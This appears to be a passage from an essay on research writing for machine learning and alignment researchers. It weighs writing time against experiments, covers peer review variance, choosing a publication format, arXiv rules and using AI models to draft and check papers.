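In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that in a simplified version of such a network, each neuron settles on one of the basic matrix representations of the group. This supports one part of Chughtai and colleagues' original idea, their description of individual neurons, but it does not show that the network multiplies matrices in the way they proposed.

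Nanda now uses the case to warn authors that even a complex prediction can come true for the wrong reasons. His question, whether the evidence could be true and the claim false, was the right one to ask here, but answering it required an explanation that nobody on the team had thought of. Wu and colleagues found a gap that the earlier papers had missed when they tried to write a proof. They could not prove accuracy for some networks, and so discovered that they did not understand those networks. Nanda advises authors to ask others for rival explanations and then, after a reasonable effort, to accept that they may have missed something. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]."

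## Deciding how much writing is enough and what to give to an AI

Wu and colleagues' attempt at a proof exposed a gap in Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's explanation of how networks combine group elements. More weeks of drafting would probably not have fixed the explanation. Writing competes for time with research like this proof attempt, so setting aside more time for writing can leave a project worse off.

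### Time taken from experiments

A week of writing displaces whatever the author would otherwise have done that week. In a 12-week project, Hamming's half takes ten more working days than Nanda's month, and the invented team needed exactly ten days to run its missing control. If it had spent those days polishing the paper instead, the paper would have been better written but its result would have been weaker.

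Much of Nanda's month already goes to experiments, so this objection applies mainly to the later hours, when the claims are settled and the author is improving sentences. Listing the claims and outlining the paper take about three days, and these steps are the most likely to change what the team does next. Some late work on wording also strengthens the evidence. Carlini has several times done hours of extra work so that he could write "usually" instead of "sometimes".

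An author can check whether a draft needs more work by asking someone new to the project to read it and state the claims and the main evidence. If the reader gets these right and raises no new alternative explanation, another experiment will probably do more good than another week of editing. If the reader gets them wrong, the draft needs more work, and the author may have what Nanda calls the illusion of transparency, the false sense that what is obvious to the author is obvious to the reader.

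Extra writing can also be worthwhile long after the claims are settled. Carlini spent much more time than usual writing a paper on membership inference (working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data) because he wanted to change how the field studied the problem. He says the exact method no longer really matters, but people still cite the paper because it explained the subject better than anything before it. He picked this example because it succeeded, and few papers are meant to redirect a field, but a month of writing may be too little for those that are.

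### Writing for acceptance

Some polish only helps a paper get accepted. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda warns that people who write mainly for a conference may choose evidence that reviewers will like over evidence that would settle the question.

In *Throwback Thursday*, Colin Raffel (2026) argues that the machine learning community gives paper acceptance too much weight. He wrote the essay in May 2021 and published it in February 2026, when he still mostly agreed with it. He suspects that some submissions are clearly bad, a few are clearly outstanding, and the rest form a "messy middle" where acceptance is close to a coin flip. Outstanding papers are rare and slow to write, so a researcher judged by the number of acceptances does best by writing many middling papers and resubmitting them until they get in. The extra submissions give reviewers more to read and make their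 decisions more random, which strengthens the incentive to write many middling papers.

Raffel was relying on an experiment that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had run some years earlier. In 2021 the conference ran a larger version, in which two independent committees reviewed about 10% of the submissions. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the conference's own report, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

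These figures imply that each committee accepted just under 23% of the papers, and that a paper rejected by one had about a 15% chance with the other. They fit a conference where 5% of papers are certain to get in and about half, the middling ones, have a 35% chance. They don't fit a literal coin flip well, because middling papers with a 50% chance would have to make up 46% of submissions to cause that much disagreement, and would then fill every accepted place. At a 35% chance, a middling paper submitted three times has a 73% chance of getting in at least once if the decisions are independent, so there is still an incentive to resubmit.

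The experiment, which Nanda cites as evidence that peer review is bad at finding the truth, measured agreement between two committees, and both can accept a false result. The organisers also didn't vary how well the papers were written, so an author can't use the experiment to estimate how much a week of polishing would improve the odds of acceptance.

A student who needs publications can't ignore whether papers get accepted. Raffel has hired students with no first-author papers, but he admits that much of academia counts them. Nanda thinks a first paper or two at a top conference could meaningfully help a career. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he generally recommends a compromise to the people he mentors. They spend most of the project doing the best science they can, then package it for reviewers near the end. If the packaging makes the work noticeably worse,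 they can undo it before posting the preprint. This adds some writing, but it keeps reviewers' tastes from influencing the choice of question.

### Abandoning a weak project

Carlini saves writing time by finishing fewer papers. Most of the projects he drops do not work, but he also recommends dropping some that do. He would stop a project if, after a month of promising results, he saw that it could become a paper but not a good one. He would even abandon an unremarkable paper that was 90% complete if something far more important came along, because he thinks some papers matter a hundred times as much as others.

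He starts five papers for each one he finishes. If all five produced enough to write up, and each write-up took a month of 20 working days, writing them all would take 100 working days instead of 20. Writing up only one actually saves less than those 80 days, because many projects fail before there is anything to write.

This policy depends on judging a paper's impact before it is done, which Carlini calls remarkably hard. He also warns that new ideas always sound more exciting than ones a researcher has been working on for months. A beginner is poorly equipped to judge a paper's impact and may learn more by finishing it. For practice, Carlini writes some papers that are only good enough, and he says they help him discover better ideas.

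If a team drops an idea without telling anyone, another team may repeat the work for months. Carlini suggests turning an abandoned project into a workshop paper or a blog post. Even a page stating the idea, the experiments and the reason for stopping would help the next person.

### Choosing a format

Nanda says the form of a write-up doesn't really matter, as long as it clearly presents evidence strong enough to inform someone's opinion. An author can therefore save time on layout and elegant prose, but not on stating what the experiments were and how far they support the claims.

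The costs in this table are rough judgements, apart from the two-day limit, which Luna Dong recommends for informal papers.

| Format | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Research note | Up to two days | Telling colleagues what worked, what failed and why a project stopped |
| Blog post | Days to weeks, with no page limit or reviewers | Getting a result or practical advice to readers quickly |
| Preprint | Full methods, references and appendices | Giving other researchers a complete account to check and cite |
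| Conference paper | A preprint's costs, plus a deadline, a page limit and a wait for reviews | Earning career credit and getting outside criticism |

Even a blog post can take a long time to write. Carlini, who says he is a slow writer, took eight months to write his post on winning best paper awards. A team that is unsure how much writing a result deserves can start with a note and expand it if readers find it useful.

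Conference papers have little room for practical know-how. Nanda's examples are the steps that finally made an experiment work, advice on choosing training settings, and a hunch the author can't fully defend. He thinks these are often among the most valuable things a project produces, and regrets that authors usually discard them. He would put them in the first appendix or in a companion blog post, where the author can write more freely. Appendices also need less polish, because few people read them.

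On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv introduced a submission limit for all authors. Boboris (2026) describes the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap, after arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Gooding (2026) gives the limit as two submissions a month, which few alignment teams will reach. Another rule matters more to someone who wants to explain other people's research, as Olah and Carter recommend. Antoniak (2026) notes in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that arXiv no longer accepts unpublished review papers in computer science, so a survey may have to start as a blog post.

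### What an AI draft replaces

The 20-day plan gave seven days to a full draft, but a language model can now produce one in minutes. The best-known advice against relying on such drafts is from November 2024, when models were much weaker. Sebastian Farquhar wrote in *How to Write ML Papers* that almost nobody should use a language model to draft text. Some of his reasons depended on the models of the time, which he found long-winded and poor at explaining novel things. He also argued that bad writers need the practice and that authors learn about their work by deciding how to describe it, and these two reasons apply however good the model is. Agustinus Kristiadi's *Writing Advice for Fledging Machine Learning Researchers* similarly compares drafting with AI to having a personal trainer lift the weights for you.

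In May 2025 Nanda was more permissive. He suggested that an author with writer's block could give a model the outline and some relevant papers and ask for a first draft, but he told authors not to just copy the result into the paper. The draft sometimes contains good ideas, and he finds that frustration with a bad one can also get an author writing. He had gone further with his own April post, where he thanked Gemini 2.5 Pro as his "co-author". He had given the model a long voice memo and a large collection of his old posts, so it was working from opinions he had already formed, unlike a model asked for a draft before the author has decided on the claims.

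Farquhar recommends other uses of AI. He suggests asking a model to paraphrase a passage, because where it gets the meaning wrong, the author could often explain it better. He also suggests asking for a harsh review and repeatedly telling the model to be more critical. In *Don't let LLMs write for you*, the editor Justis Mills describes showing an abstract to Claude, which raised two small objections. Mills agreed with one and fixed the problem in his own words.

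Under these suggestions, authors still describe the work themselves. Suppose the team with the probe, the classifier that predicts a language model's errors, asks an AI to write its methods section from an outline that doesn't say how the team chose which layer to probe. The AI might assume the standard procedure and write that the team used a separate validation set, when the team actually used the test questions, which inflated its result. A team member describing the choice from memory might have noticed the mistake, but could easily miss it when skimming a fluent paragraph. An AI with access to the code might also find the mistake, so the team should ask it to compare the draft with the code.

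AI drafting helps some authors more than others. Someone writing in a second language may spend much of their drafting time on the English instead of the argument. They could draft in their first language and have an AI translate the draft, which would keep most of the benefit Farquhar describes.

### What studies of AI-assisted papers found

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. On arXiv, adoption was associated with a 36.2% increase in papers overall, 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.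 The difference fits the idea that AI saves more time for people writing in a second language.

The study does not establish that AI caused the increase. An author became an "adopter" by posting a paper, and may have done so at the start of a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues left out papers in the core AI fields to avoid confusing the effect with the growth of AI research, so the figure may not apply to alignment. An author can also post more papers by putting less into each one.

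They also found that complex prose, with longer words and sentences, went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference. This weakens part of Farquhar's case for polish. He argued that neat figures and clean text take effort, so an author who produced them may also have checked the code carefully. Polish is weaker evidence of that care when it takes almost no effort.

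Reviewers do not seem to penalise AI-sounding prose in general. *MELD* (2026), a paper about an AI-text detector, ranked ICLR abstracts by how AI-like they looked and found that acceptance rates were roughly constant except in the most AI-like tenth, where they were lower.

The effect on science as a whole also looks modest so far. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends continued. For example, computer science papers had been adopting a standard set of sections for years before ChatGPT. But they measured vocabulary, structure, topics and collaboration, and a paper with a missing control can look normal on all of those.

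None of these studies tested whether authors who draft by hand notice more gaps than authors who use AI, so Farquhar's claim that authors learn by writing still rests on the same indirect evidence.

### What authors still have to check

arXiv allows authors to use AI, but each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", according to Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a model's output. Examples include nonexistent references and a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a ban, and authors can appeal (TechSpot). Conferences set their own rules, which authors need to read before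 drafting.

An author can avoid a ban and still publish a badly checked paper. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from newer AI search tools and found that they almost never invent sources. A more common problem is a real paper cited for a claim it does not support. To catch that, someone has to open the paper and read the relevant passage. Authors also have to check every number against the results and every method description against the code.

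### The 20-day plan with AI

The next table adjusts the earlier plan for a team that writes its own outline and uses AI for much of the drafting and editing. The numbers are again invented.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and outline | 3 | 3 |
| Full draft | 7 | 3 |
| Checking AI text against results, code and sources | 0 | 2 |
| Outside feedback | 3 | 3 |
| Final edit | 6 | 4 |
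| Submission | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

Drafting and editing take six fewer days, but the extra checking adds two. Outside feedback takes as long as before because colleagues still need time to read.

AI may speed up experiments more than writing. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) describes giving an AI agent a set of experiments that would have taken him or a student a day or two. The agent wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs in 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Raffel expects people to use this speed to produce more mediocre papers, but hopes they will instead drop weak projects and aim higher, since a project that took less effort is easier to give up.

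Faster experiments also weaken the case for a full month. Suppose an agent cuts the missing control from ten days to four, including the time to check its code. A team that sets aside 16 days and finds the gap on the third still has nine days left after running the control. In the original example, the team set aside 20 days and had seven left after the control. This works only when people's time is the bottleneck. If the control means training a large model for two weeks, an agent can launch the run sooner, but the team still has to wait for it and should start at least a month ahead.
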